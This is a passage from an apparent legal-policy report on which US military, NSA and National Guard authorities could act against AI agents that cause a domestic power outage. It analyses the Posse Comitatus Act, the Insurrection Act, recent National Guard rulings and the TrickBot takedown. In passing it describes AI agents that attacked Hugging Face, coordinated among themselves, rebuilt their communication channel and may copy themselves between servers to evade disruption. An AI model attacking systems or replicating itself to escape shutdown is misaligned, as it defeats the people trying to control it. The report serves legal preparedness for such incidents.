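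Much of what troops do at home does not count as executing the laws. Troops who remove the agents from the operator's network at the operator's request are not enforcing a law against anyone. The Pentagon also excludes work done mainly for a military purpose, such as protecting a base's computers. *Process Dangers of Military Involvement* (Demaine and Rosen, 2012) separates homeland defence from help to civilian authorities in its analysis of what the Act prohibits. Fighting off an armed attack is homeland defence, so a mistaken finding that China had sent the agents could loosen a legal limit on troops at home as well as start a conflict abroad.

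### Three tests from Wounded Knee

In 1973, Native American activists occupied the village of Wounded Knee in South Dakota for ten weeks. The FBI and US marshals surrounded it, and the armed forces lent them vehicles and sent officers to advise them. Prosecutors later charged several people with obstructing officers who were lawfully doing their duty. The defendants replied that the military's involvement had made the officers' work unlawful. The judges in these cases developed three tests for a violation:

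- Civilian officers made direct, active use of troops to enforce the law.
- Military involvement pervaded the work of the civilian authorities.
- The military subjected citizens to power that was regulatory (controlling what they do), proscriptive (forbidding things) or compulsory (forcing them to do things).

The tests led to different results even in the Wounded Knee cases, where one judge acquitted the defendants before him and another convicted. Breyer thinks all three tests depend on whether troops enforced the law or actively helped enforce it, rather than being involved only indirectly. In later cases, courts allowed the Navy to hold a suspect on a ship for the FBI and the Air Force to tell civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft.

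In *United States v. Dreyer*, the closest precedent for a cyber incident, however, a federal appeals court found a violation of these limits. An agent of the Navy's criminal investigation service had searched for computers in Washington State that were sharing child pornography, whether or not their owners had any connection with the Navy, and the search led to a civilian. The court ruled in 2015 that this work had pervaded civilian law enforcement, but it let prosecutors use the evidence.

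### Five acts in the power case

| What the military does | Likely legal position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the power operator | Lawful | The advisers start directing the FBI's investigation |
| Scans the operator's network | Lawful with permission, to find and remove the agents | The main aim becomes collecting evidence for a prosecution |
| Orders a cloud provider to shut servers down | Unlawful | A valid exception, such as the Insurrection Act |
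| Guards a private data centre | Doubtful | Whether soldiers control who goes in and out |
| Seizes the data centre | Unlawful | A valid exception |

Advice is the easiest case because the operator can ignore it. Scanning depends more on purpose and scope. A specialist who looks for the agents on the operator's own machines is doing repair work, and can probably pass on what turns up. One who searches the records of every customer at the data centre for a suspect is much closer to *Dreyer*. (Surveillance law sets further limits on both.)

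An order to shut down servers is clearly a use of compulsory power. A general could ask the cloud provider to shut them down voluntarily, but if soldiers were at the gate, the company might reasonably take the request as an order. Even if the shutdown didn't violate the Act, officials would need authority from another law, because the Act limits what troops may do and doesn't give anyone the power to close a private business.

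Guarding a commercial data centre is harder to classify. Breyer accepted that troops protecting federal buildings are unlikely to be enforcing the law, but a commercial data centre is not federal property. Soldiers standing outside at the owner's invitation might pass the tests, but probably not if they turned away staff or searched bags.

The government might argue that a ten-minute operation to unplug servers was too minor to violate the Act. Breyer found that Marines had not broken it when they briefly detained a veteran at a federal building in Los Angeles, because the incident was isolated and they quickly handed him to the police. But a planned operation to take over someone's servers, ordered from Washington, would be much harder to excuse.

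### The Insurrection Act

Congress has allowed some exceptions, and the Insurrection Act is the broadest. It has five sections:

- Section 251 lets the president help a state put down an insurrection against its own government. The state legislature has to ask, or the governor if the legislature cannot meet.
- Section 252 needs no request. It applies when the president considers that "unlawful obstructions", unlawful groups or a rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
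- Section 253 covers insurrection, "domestic violence", unlawful combinations and conspiracies. They must either deprive people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect, or obstruct federal law.
- Section 254 requires a president who plans to use troops under the Act to issue a proclamation immediately, ordering the insurgents to disperse and go home within a limited time.
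- Section 255 counts Guam and the Virgin Islands as states.

Breyer writes that the Insurrection Act sets "meaningful guardrails", because a president needs a request from the state or has to find that the courts or state officials cannot enforce the law. But his summary leaves out the second half of Section 253, which covers obstruction of federal law. The limits look weaker with that half included, because it requires neither a request nor a failure by the state. A 1792 version required a court to find that ordinary proceedings had failed before the president could act under what is now Section 252, but Congress later removed that requirement.

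In the power case, Section 252 would be hard to invoke honestly on the first day, because the courts would still be open and a judge could sign a warrant for the rented servers that afternoon.

### Whether software can be an insurrection

The Act is worded for human insurgents, who can read a proclamation and have homes to return to. A conspiracy also requires people who agree to do something. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages and divided up work, which looks a little like an unlawful combination, but American law does not treat a program as a person who can commit a crime.

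It is therefore more useful to ask who was using the agents. If a domestic group had sent them to stop federal agencies from working, its members could count as insurgents using the agents as weapons. The FBI would normally handle criminals seeking a ransom. If the cause was operator error or autonomous misbehaviour, there would be no insurgents to order home. To invoke the Act, officials would therefore have to make a claim about human intent, and they might not know for weeks whether it was true.

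A government lawyer's best argument would rest on the phrase "unlawful obstructions", since Section 252 does not specify who or what must cause them. The lawyer would still have to identify a broken law and explain why the courts could not deal with it.

More plausibly, the president could invoke the Act against looters if a long blackout led to looting. Section 253 allows whatever measures the president "considers necessary" to suppress the violence, and officials might claim that switching off the servers was necessary because it would restore power. This stretches the text, but courts have traditionally been reluctant to second-guess such judgements. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court treated the president as the judge of whether an emergency justified calling out the militia.

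### Weapons of mass destruction

Most other exceptions are narrow, such as those that let troops remove trespassers from national parks or enforce quarantines. Another, Section 282 of Title 10, covers emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. The attorney general must ask for help, and both the attorney general and the defense secretary must find that an emergency exists. The weapon must pose a serious threat, and the necessary civilian expertise must not be readily available. Even then, troops generally may not make arrests or directly participate in searching for and seizing evidence unless lives are in immediate danger and civilian officers cannot act.

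This exception would not help with the rented servers. The criminal laws behind Section 282 cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons and bombs, so AI agents that cut off electricity fall outside them even if people die in the blackout. The exception would matter more if someone had used an AI system to make a pathogen. Military specialists could help contain the pathogen, but Section 282 would not clearly let them shut down the model that helped design it.

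### The Los Angeles deployment

Presidents have also tried to use troops at home without the Insurrection Act. In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids, Trump sent about 4,000 members of the California National Guard and 700 Marines to Los Angeles. He relied on Section 12406 of Title 10, which lets a president take Guard members into federal service during an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president cannot execute federal law "with the regular forces". As JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) explains, California's lawsuit raised the separate issues of whether Trump could lawfully take over the Guard and what the troops could do once he had.

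Breyer held a three-day trial on the second issue in August 2025. The evidence showed that Army officers knew the rules. At a briefing on June 7, everyone agreed that the Act would bar the troops from law enforcement, and their training slides listed 12 forbidden functions. The Pentagon then told them that four of the 12 (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) were allowed when protecting federal property, staff or work. An Army representative also coached federal agencies to write "protection" instead of "security" in their requests for troops.

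Breyer ruled on September 2 that the deployment had violated the Act. Troops had blocked roads and set up perimeters during raids, and at one remote site they outnumbered the federal agents by about 100. He barred the Pentagon from using troops in California for tasks including searches, seizures and evidence collection, unless a valid exception applied. In the power case, a request for "network protection" could mean repairing the operator's computers or searching a customer's files. Under Breyer's approach, the label would not decide whether the request was lawful.

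Judge Breyer's ruling may not last. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit issued a one-page order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2026) pausing what appears to be the appeal of that ruling until the court had decided related National Guard cases. Mirasola (2025), in *The Lingering Uncertainty in Judge Breyer's Newsom v. Trump Ruling*, credits the judge with uncovering important facts but thinks he left critical legal questions unanswered.

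### Inherent protective power

The Pentagon's main defence was that the president does not need a statute to protect federal property, staff and work. It argued that this power comes from his constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out, and that it overrides the Posse Comitatus Act. Government lawyers cited two Supreme Court cases. *In re Neagle* (1890) suggested that a president could send soldiers to guard the mail, and *In re Debs* (1895) described the army as available to clear obstructions to interstate commerce.

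Breyer answered that the Act allows only express exceptions, and that an inherent power is by definition unwritten. He added that *Neagle* was about a marshal rather than a soldier, and that *Debs* concerned the powers of the federal government as a whole. He also thought the claimed power would have no limit, since soldiers could accompany any tax inspector whose job carried some risk.

He relied most on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, which strikes had threatened to close during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The steel mills are a good comparison for the data centre because both are private property that a president wants to control in an emergency. The Court ruled against Truman even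 though his orders did not involve soldiers.

The argument for inherent power still has support on the Supreme Court. In a dissent quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, Justice Samuel Alito asked why that power would not justify using the Guard to protect federal officers and property. Few people would object to soldiers stopping a mob from burning down a courthouse, but the argument is much weaker for protecting a private power company. If soldiers could protect the company because federal offices need electricity, they could protect almost any business the government depends on.

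The Pentagon claims a narrower emergency authority in its directive on civil support. Commanders may act temporarily against large, unexpected civil disturbances if local authorities have lost control and there is no time to ask the president. AI agents inside a computer network are not a civil disturbance in any ordinary sense.

### "Regular forces" and the Illinois case

The Supreme Court considered Trump's use of the Guard in a case from Chicago. He had called about 300 Illinois Guard members into federal service in October 2025, again saying that he could not execute the law with the regular forces. The government took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers, such as immigration agents. Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort* describes a brief by the law professor Marty Lederman, who argued that the phrase meant the regular military.

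Lederman's reading prevailed on December 23, 2025, when the Supreme Court refused, six to three, to let the deployment go ahead. Under that reading, a president can use this part of Section 12406 only if he is unable to execute the law even with the Army, so it is not enough that civilian officers are overwhelmed. This test assumes that the Army could lawfully execute the law. The majority found that the government had "failed to identify a source of authority" for the Army to do so, according to *Supreme Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois* (Richardson, 2025).

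The government argued that the Posse Comitatus Act did not apply because protecting federal staff was not executing the laws. The majority also noted that, if so, the government could hardly cite a need to protect staff as evidence that the president was unable to execute the laws.

The decision was preliminary. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that it might lead presidents to use regular troops more and the Guard less, according to Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump's National Guard Occupation of Chicago*. In the power case, a president who could not take over the state's Guard cyber unit might send active-duty specialists instead. These specialists would know less about local companies and would not answer to the governor.

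### The October 2026 ruling

The Los Angeles deployment had ended by the time the appeals court decided whether Trump could take over California's Guard. The Justice Department tried to drop its appeal, but the judges refused, according to *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (Moore, 2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reported that a divided panel ruled against the president on October 23, 2026. The same court had allowed the deployment to continue in June 2025, when it asked only whether Trump had a plausible basis for his decision and had acted in good faith.

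Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, draws two main lessons from the decision: courts can review a president's claim of an emergency and should give it only limited deference, and "rebellion" has a narrow meaning. The California governor's office, quoted in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), stressed the court's finding that the claim of a rebellion was not even "a colorable assessment". If violent street protests do not amount to a rebellion, software with no known human purpose behind it probably does not either.

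### Applying the rulings to the power operator

Under the Guard decisions, a president could not take over the state's Guard simply by announcing that the FBI and CISA were overwhelmed, and judges would probably examine a claim that the AI agents were a rebellion. Neither decision deals with invasion, the remaining ground in Section 12406 for taking over the Guard. If officials believed that a foreign state was running the agents, they might call the intrusion an invasion, and a court would have to decide whether a country can invade through a computer network.

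The courts have also not settled whether a president has inherent power to protect federal property with active-duty troops, or how closely judges would review a use of the Insurrection Act. All the recent cases involved soldiers on the street, so *Dreyer* is still the closest case on work done remotely, but the investigator in that case was looking for a crime rather than trying to stop one in progress.

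Timing may matter more than any of these gaps, because soldiers could disconnect the rented servers in an afternoon and courts are slower. Breyer first ruled against the Los Angeles deployment within days, but the appeals court suspended his order and did not itself rule against the president until 16 months after the troops arrived. The law also offers few remedies afterwards. The Congressional Research Service knows of only a handful of prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act, and Breyer notes that nobody can use it to sue for damages.

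The Congressional Research Service concludes that compliance with the Act normally depends on the military's own restraint. The Brennan Center thinks that norms protect the principle better than the Act's text does, and wants Congress to strengthen the law. In Los Angeles, officers who knew the rules still followed Pentagon instructions to make exceptions, which supports the Brennan Center's worry. For the power operator, the most useful safeguard may be a fast civilian response, because the president would have much less reason to send soldiers if the FBI applied for a warrant for the servers on the first morning.

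## What Cyber Command and the NSA may do in a domestic AI incident

A warrant could deal with the rented servers in the American data centre, but investigators do not know where the rest of the power operator's attackers are running. If some of them are abroad, the FBI cannot simply seize the machines. The president might then look to Cyber Command and the NSA, which both have people skilled at breaking into foreign networks, but their legal powers fit the case less well than their skills do. Cyber Command's clearest authority is to act against foreign powers on foreign networks, and the NSA can issue orders only about the government's own most sensitive systems.

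### Two organisations and one commander

Cyber Command dates from 2010 and became a full combatant command in 2018. The Congressional Research Service describes a force of 133 teams, with more than 6,200 people in May 2018, divided by job:

- National mission teams watch adversaries and block attacks on the country.
- Combat mission teams carry out cyber operations for other military commands.
- Protection teams defend the Pentagon's networks.
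- Support teams provide analysis and planning for the national and combat teams.

The power operator would want a protection team, which normally defends networks. A national mission team would be more useful against servers abroad.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects national security systems. It shares a campus with Cyber Command at Fort Meade, Maryland, and one officer runs both, an arrangement called the "dual hat". General Joshua Rudd has held both posts since March 2026, when the Senate confirmed him 71 to 29. According to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*, William Hartman had been acting chief since the previous April, after General Timothy Haugh was fired. Rudd made his career in special operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* points out that he had no direct cyber experience,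 though he told senators that special operations and cyber work are now closely linked.

Rudd's powers depend on which job he is doing. As NSA director, he can gather intelligence from a foreign server. Disrupting that server is normally a military operation, which he would run as head of Cyber Command. He would need approval from the president or the defense secretary, unless they had already delegated that authority.

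Officials originally meant the dual hat to be temporary, according to MeriTalk. The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* describes the long argument over ending it. Hartman told senators that the arrangement let him move with "speed and agility", and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that each organisation does better than it could alone. But some intelligence officials think Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources. Others dislike having a uniformed officer in charge of the world's largest spy agency, or think the two jobs are too big for one person.

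In 2025, the administration shelved a plan to separate Cyber Command and the NSA because senior officials expected the split to take up to three years and the rebuilding another three. Congress then barred the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the Cyber Command commander's responsibilities, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes the restriction as conditional, so a later split is still possible. Rudd said at a hearing in January 2026 that he would evaluate the arrangement, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

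The argument that a shared commander speeds the response is strongest when the target is known and abroad. In the power case, much of the delay at home would come from permissions and warrants, which a shared commander cannot speed up. The arrangement also has a drawback when nobody knows the cause, because the officer who would run a counter-attack also heads the agency whose intelligence would justify it. An early mistake at Fort Meade might therefore be challenged less than if Cyber Command and the NSA had separate chiefs.

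Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber, is outside the chain of command that runs from the president to Rudd. She told Congress that she supervises Cyber Command's readiness, specialist equipment and civilian staff but not its operations (Sutton, 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). She can still influence those operations as the secretary's principal adviser on cyber matters.

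### Defending military networks

Cyber Command can defend the Pentagon's own networks without knowing who or what caused the incident. If the agents reached a base's computers, a protection team could start removing the agents immediately.

Bases also depend on civilian companies for power. A 2021 law in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* required the Pentagon to map the networks and equipment its most important assets rely on, and to improve their defences. The law covers some assets outside the department if they are essential to military operations. The power operator might therefore appear on a Pentagon map, but the law does not let a military team enter the company's network without permission.

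This part of the mission may grow. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon is shaping its next cyber strategy* says the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, which protects the department's networks, is working on a joint task force to defend critical infrastructure.

### Operating abroad

Section 394 of Title 10 is the main statute for operations beyond the military's networks. It directs the defense secretary to prepare cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized", to conduct them to defend the United States and its allies. In 2018 Congress confirmed that such operations can take place outside any armed conflict. It also classed secret ones as traditional military activities, which exempts them from the rules for covert action. Those rules normally require a written finding by the president and notice to the intelligence committees.

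Congress has since passed three provisions for particular enemies.

| Provision | Target | What has to happen first | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2019 | Russia, China, North Korea or Iran | The president or the defense secretary finds an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the government or people | "Foreign cyberspace" |
| Defence act for fiscal 2023 | Any foreign power | The president finds such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure | "Foreign cyberspace" |
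| Defence act for fiscal 2024 | Mexican criminal organisations | The groups are smuggling drugs, people or weapons, or committing other crimes, across the southern border | No limit stated |

The four-country provision became law in August 2018. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others*, Congress was rebuking the first Trump administration for "passivity" and wanted the military to do more. The next month, the White House acknowledged that it had replaced its own rules for such operations. Former officials say the old rules, a classified directive from 2012, required several agencies to approve any significant operation. The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, is also classified and reportedly gives Cyber Command's chief more authority.

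The word "campaign" could matter in the power case, because a single intrusion at one company may not count as a campaign, even if a foreign state is responsible. The finding would be much easier to defend if the agents had also attacked other utilities.

Congress checks most of this afterwards. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive cyber operation and brief them every quarter. If the president delegates new authority for cyber operations to the secretary of defence, the armed services committees must be told within 15 days. They also receive a list of the countries where that authority may be used under plans the secretary has approved. These rules help Congress spot a pattern of overreach, but they would not stop a mistaken operation on the first night of a blackout.

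### An AI system with no state behind it

The laws for foreign powers do not cover an AI system acting on its own. No government had sent the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Even if they had been running on servers abroad, neither the 2019 nor the 2023 provision would have covered a military operation against them. A statement of national cyber policy that Congress passed in 2018 is similarly limited to attacks by foreign powers "with the intent to" cause casualties, disrupt American society or do comparable harm.

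A government lawyer could look for broader authority in section 394, which allows operations to defend the country "including" in response to a foreign power. That wording makes a foreign attack one example of what the military may respond to. The section also expressly preserves the secretary's other powers. The lawyer could also cite a provision of the defence act for fiscal 2012, which affirms that the military may conduct offensive cyber operations to defend the nation and its interests if the president directs it to, and does not mention a foreign power.

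However, Congress has repeatedly named specific targets, and it would hardly have needed a special law for Mexican criminal organisations if the military could already act against anybody. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because Congress sometimes passes such laws to encourage operations it already considers legal. The president could probably order a limited operation against stateless agents abroad, but with less explicit support from Congress than for one against China.

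Officials have clearer legal authority to act abroad quickly if a foreign state is responsible for the incident. This could affect how they read the evidence, because an official who wants to act abroad quickly has a reason to favour that explanation.

The 2019 and 2023 provisions also apply only in "foreign cyberspace", which they do not define. The rented servers are in the United States, so they would probably fall outside both provisions even if the customer were a Chinese intelligence officer. This gives foreign intelligence services a good reason to rent American servers. AI agents might also copy themselves from a server abroad to one in Ohio during a Cyber Command operation. Cyber Command would then have to stop and hand over to the FBI, or find another legal basis to continue.

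Section 394 contains no such geographical limit, but it does not override the Posse Comitatus Act or the rules on searching private computers. According to the Congressional Research Service, military cyber forces may help after a major attack on domestic infrastructure only when someone with authority directs them to.

### TrickBot and missions to allied networks

The nearest precedent for military action against non-government attackers is the operation against TrickBot, a botnet, or network of infected computers under remote control, of at least a million machines. Russian-speaking criminals used it to steal bank details and spread ransomware. In October 2020, The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command had disrupted TrickBot in the weeks before the presidential election, when officials feared ransomware attacks on voting systems.

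The security journalist Brian Krebs had already described the method, in which someone sent the infected computers a new configuration file that told each one to look for instructions at its own address instead of the criminals' servers. Some of those computers were probably in the United States, so an operation against a foreign gang may have changed how domestic computers behaved.

Microsoft attacked the same botnet through the courts. A federal judge in Virginia allowed the company to have some of the servers disabled, and it soon reported that it and its partners had knocked out 94% of TrickBot's critical infrastructure. The criminals rebuilt, and the botnet survived until early 2022. Officials had not expected the military operation to destroy it permanently. A few weeks' disruption may have been enough to protect an election, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of that disruption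 Cyber Command caused.

The TrickBot operation suggests that the Pentagon did not think its target had to be a foreign government, although it has not published its legal reasoning. The comparison with AI agents is weaker technically, because TrickBot's machines needed instructions from central servers, whereas an AI agent can continue its task after losing contact with the others. OpenAI's agents also rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. Disrupting agents abroad might give the power operator some time, but its staff would still have to block the route the agents used to get in.

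Cyber Command has more experience working inside other people's networks by invitation. Its "hunt-forward" teams search allied governments' systems for intruders and share what they find. One team worked in Ukraine in the months before Russia's 2022 invasion. Haugh told senators in 2024 that there had been 22 such missions in 17 countries the year before, and that they had led to the public release of more than 90 samples of malicious software. Other defenders can use those samples, but the figures don't measure how many attacks the missions prevented. In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to develop measures of the missions' effectiveness, criteria for choosing missions, and guidance on agreements with host countries.

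These missions are a good model for work on the power operator's own network, where a military team would also be present by invitation, but not for dealing with a data centre that refuses to let the team in.

Results are also hard to judge when Cyber Command supports a conventional attack. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, writes that Trump attributed the power cuts during the US operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro to a cyberattack. Experts said that cyber operations may have contributed, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the cuts.

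### What the NSA can order

The NSA's strongest defensive power covers national security systems, which process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. Under Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (June 2026), the NSA's director is the "National Manager" for these systems. If the director knows of or reasonably suspects a substantial threat to them, or if intelligence shows that an adversary has the ability and intent to attack them, he can send an emergency directive to the head of the agency concerned. The directive can require any lawful step to protect the system, such as disconnecting it, even if a contractor runs it for the agency.

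The first of these grounds does not require an adversary. If the agents reached a classified network at the Department of Energy, Rudd could order the department to isolate that network on the first day, without knowing whose agents they were. This ground suits an AI emergency much better than the laws on operations abroad do.

NSPM-12 also took a power away from the NSA. The director could previously issue standing directives, but the memorandum gave that job to the Committee on National Security Systems. A National Security Council official chairs the committee, and its members come from the Pentagon, the intelligence director's office, the White House budget office and the NSA. The NSA keeps the emergency power, provides the committee's permanent staff and gives technical advice. The NSA director must tell an agency's chief information officer before examining that agency's systems, and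 helps the systems' owners on request.

The memorandum also orders new standards for reporting incidents on these systems, in three steps of up to 60 days each. If every step took the full 60 days, agencies would not finish updating their response plans until around December 2026.

None of this lets the NSA give orders to a power company. If the company also ran a classified system for the government, a directive could apply to that system but not to the equipment that supplies electricity.

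### Advice to industry and model testing

The NSA can still advise companies, though they can ignore the advice. It set up an AI Security Center in 2023, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires its director to develop guidance on protecting AI systems, according to Legis1. In the power case, the agency could warn other utilities about the flaw the agents had used, or tell CISA that it had seen similar activity abroad.

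The NSA also helps test AI models before an incident occurs. It was a founding member of a government taskforce that studies the national security risks of advanced models, including hacking. The taskforce's chair is a civilian body in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The executive order of June 2026 also gave the NSA a role in deciding which models the government should see early.

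Test results could be useful within hours of an attack. If the NSA had already studied the model behind the agents, its staff might recognise how the agents worked and know what they were likely to try next. But membership of the taskforce gives the NSA no power to make the developer hand over logs or shut the model down.

### Money and people

Cyber Command is seeking much more money for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reports that the command's budget request for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027. The command wants tools that can sort through large amounts of data, identify malicious activity and respond faster than people can. Its current projects are scattered, and one official described everyone as doing "their own 'home brew' thing".

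The defence bill for fiscal 2026 authorised about $73 million for Cyber Command's cyberspace operations and $314 million to run its headquarters, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025).

Money will not quickly solve the shortage of people. Otto reported that in September 2026 Sutton said of the Pentagon's cyber capabilities that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have". She had told Congress in April that the department had trouble recruiting, keeping and training specialists, partly because private companies pay well. The CYBERCOM 2.0 reform programme is meant to fix this, but it is recent. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that supporting a war may leave Cyber Command with less capacity to defend infrastructure at home.

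The NSA has lost nearly 2,000 staff since Trump returned to office, according to *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (Intelligence Online, 2026). In September Rudd began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the centers should be fully working by January 2027 and that Rudd expects the speed of the change to "break things". A dedicated AI center should eventually make it clearer whom to call about rogue agents. It is not yet clear under the plan what will happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private companies.

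### The power operator, at home and abroad

The cause of the incident makes less difference to Cyber Command's and the NSA's powers than one might expect.

| Where the agents are | If a foreign state sent them | If nobody sent them |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's network | A military team can help on request, with the operator's permission | The same |
| Rented servers in the United States | The FBI acts with a warrant, or the data centre cooperates | The same |
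| A military network | Cyber Command removes them | The same |
| A civilian agency's classified network | The NSA can issue an emergency directive | The same |
| Servers abroad | The president can use the 2023 provision after finding a campaign of attacks | The president has only general authority; the host country or server company may be able to act |

In a domestic incident, Cyber Command and the NSA would mostly support CISA and the FBI. If Cyber Command broke into the rented servers remotely and deleted the agents, it would raise much the same legal problem as sending troops to unplug the machines. Deleting a customer's programs without consent is a use of compulsory power even if no soldier enters the building. The deletion could also destroy evidence of who had rented the servers.

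Suppose the NSA then finds more of the agents on commercial servers in the Netherlands. The quickest lawful step may be to call the server company or the Dutch authorities, who could preserve the data and shut down the servers. Cyber Command could provide a team if the Dutch wanted one. An American operation without Dutch consent could violate Dutch sovereignty, and the United States could not easily justify it as a countermeasure if the Netherlands had done nothing wrong.

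The case for a military operation would be stronger if the host government refused to help, or if the agents were about to cause another blackout and nobody could reach the company in time. Officials would still need to check with the FBI first, because the agents in the American data centre might notice that the others had disappeared and change their behaviour before investigators had copied the servers.

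## National Guard cyber units in state emergencies

The governor could have a military team at the power operator while CISA and the Pentagon were still working out the paperwork for federal specialists. Many states have National Guard units trained to defend computer networks, and a governor can call one out without federal approval. So far, these units have mostly dealt with ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them.

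In *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*, Topping (2026) traces National Guard cyber units to teams the Guard created in 1999 to prepare for the Y2K computer bug. Their successors are small groups that defend the Guard's own networks and can help civilian agencies. The Army National Guard added its first cyber protection team, a separate kind of unit, in 2014.

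Minnesota has used its National Guard cyber specialists in two well-documented emergencies. According to the Minnesota National Guard's *Cyber Coordination Cell* (2026), the state has about 50 of them: 40 soldiers in the 177th Cyber Protection Team, five people in a smaller defensive unit and four full-time coordinators. About 90% have full-time civilian jobs. Their specialised training takes seven months to two years, so a governor cannot train more during an emergency.

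### From a call for help to a governor's order

In Minnesota, a public body under attack phones the state duty officer, the Guard's operations centre or the state's IT agency, and the request goes to the governor's office. The Guard describes itself as a last resort and lists these criteria:

- The emergency is beyond what local, tribal and state governments can control, and they have exhausted their civilian resources.
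- Commercial firms cannot supply the help.
- The public has lost a service, and there is an immediate and substantial threat to health, safety or welfare.
- The Guard does only what it can do better than any other agency.

The Guard adds that a public body on a fixed budget can easily meet the commercial test. A private power company that can afford contractors might fail it unless every suitable firm was busy. Minnesota also explains this process to governments rather than companies, so the power company might need a county or state agency to request the Guard's help on its behalf.

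The order activating the Guard can be very short. *Emergency Executive Order 26-06 Providing Assistance to Winona County* (Walz, 2026) let the head of the state's Guard put people and equipment on state active duty, buy whatever the mission needed and charge the costs to the state's general fund. It did not give the soldiers permission to access the county's computers. That permission has to come from the owner, and without it a Guard team could break anti-hacking laws.

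The power operator's lawyers would have the same questions about data and liability as they would for federal specialists. A written agreement with the Guard should also specify which systems the team may change rather than only inspect, and when its access ends. The operator and the state could sign off on most of these terms in advance.

### What changes with each legal status

The same team could work at the power operator under any of the three legal statuses. The governor commands the team except under Title 10, and the state pays for it only on state active duty.

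| | State active duty | Title 32 | Title 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the team gets there | The governor orders it | The governor orders it after the Pentagon agrees to fund the mission | The president mobilises it |
| Work on the operator's network | With the operator's permission | The same, within the mission that the Pentagon approved | The same, if the Pentagon approves support |
| Helping police search the data centre | If state law allows it | If state law and the approved mission allow it | Generally barred by the Posse Comitatus Act |

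State active duty is usually fastest because one official can order it and the state already has the money or can find it. Title 32 suits a longer response that a state cannot afford, but the governor has to wait for federal approval.

The Posse Comitatus Act does not restrict Guard specialists under the governor's command, so they could help state police copy the rented servers. The police would still need a warrant or the data centre's consent, and the governor has no authority over a data centre in another state.

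### Texas and Louisiana, 2019

In August 2019 a ransomware attack hit 22 local governments in Texas. Major General Tracy Norris of the Texas Guard recalls in a National Guard account that the state's emergency management department asked for help and a joint team of soldiers and airmen assessed the attacks. (Norris says the attack hit counties in June, but other accounts give the August date and describe the victims as mostly small local governments.) Guard members also helped Louisiana after attacks on its school districts that year. General Joseph Lengyel, then the Guard's most senior officer, said that with their help schools had opened on time and agencies had gone back to work.

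### Saint Paul, 2025

The attack on Saint Paul, Minnesota's capital, is much better documented, mainly in the city's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025). On July 25, 2025, security software flagged odd behaviour on a backup server at the city's water utility. The city hired a private response firm the next day. On July 28 the attackers tried to encrypt the city's servers, and the city shut down its whole network.

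St. Paul's mayor declared a local emergency on July 29 and asked for the Guard, and Governor Tim Walz activated it the same day. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025) reported that the city had warned the Guard's cyber unit a day or two earlier that it might need help. The unit arrived within a few hours of the formal request. It was the unit's first deployment in response to a cyberattack inside Minnesota.

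Thirteen Guard members were there at first, nine more arrived on August 4, and 34 served in all. They installed security software on thousands of devices, tightened the settings of the city's Microsoft systems and helped restore police officers' access to dispatch information in their cars. From August 10 to 12 they helped run an event in an auditorium where about 3,000 employees queued to reset their passwords and have their devices scanned.

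The Guard left on August 14, after 17 days. Emergency services had kept running, and the city had paid its staff on time and refused to pay the ransom. The attackers published some stolen data from a parks department drive. Recovery was far from over, and the city's technology staff and contractors took over the Guard's work.

The mayor called the Guard's help essential, but the private firm led the forensic work and the FBI led the criminal investigation. The city credited its clean backups with limiting the attackers' leverage. The Guard probably helped most by providing many trained people at short notice.

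### Winona County, 2026

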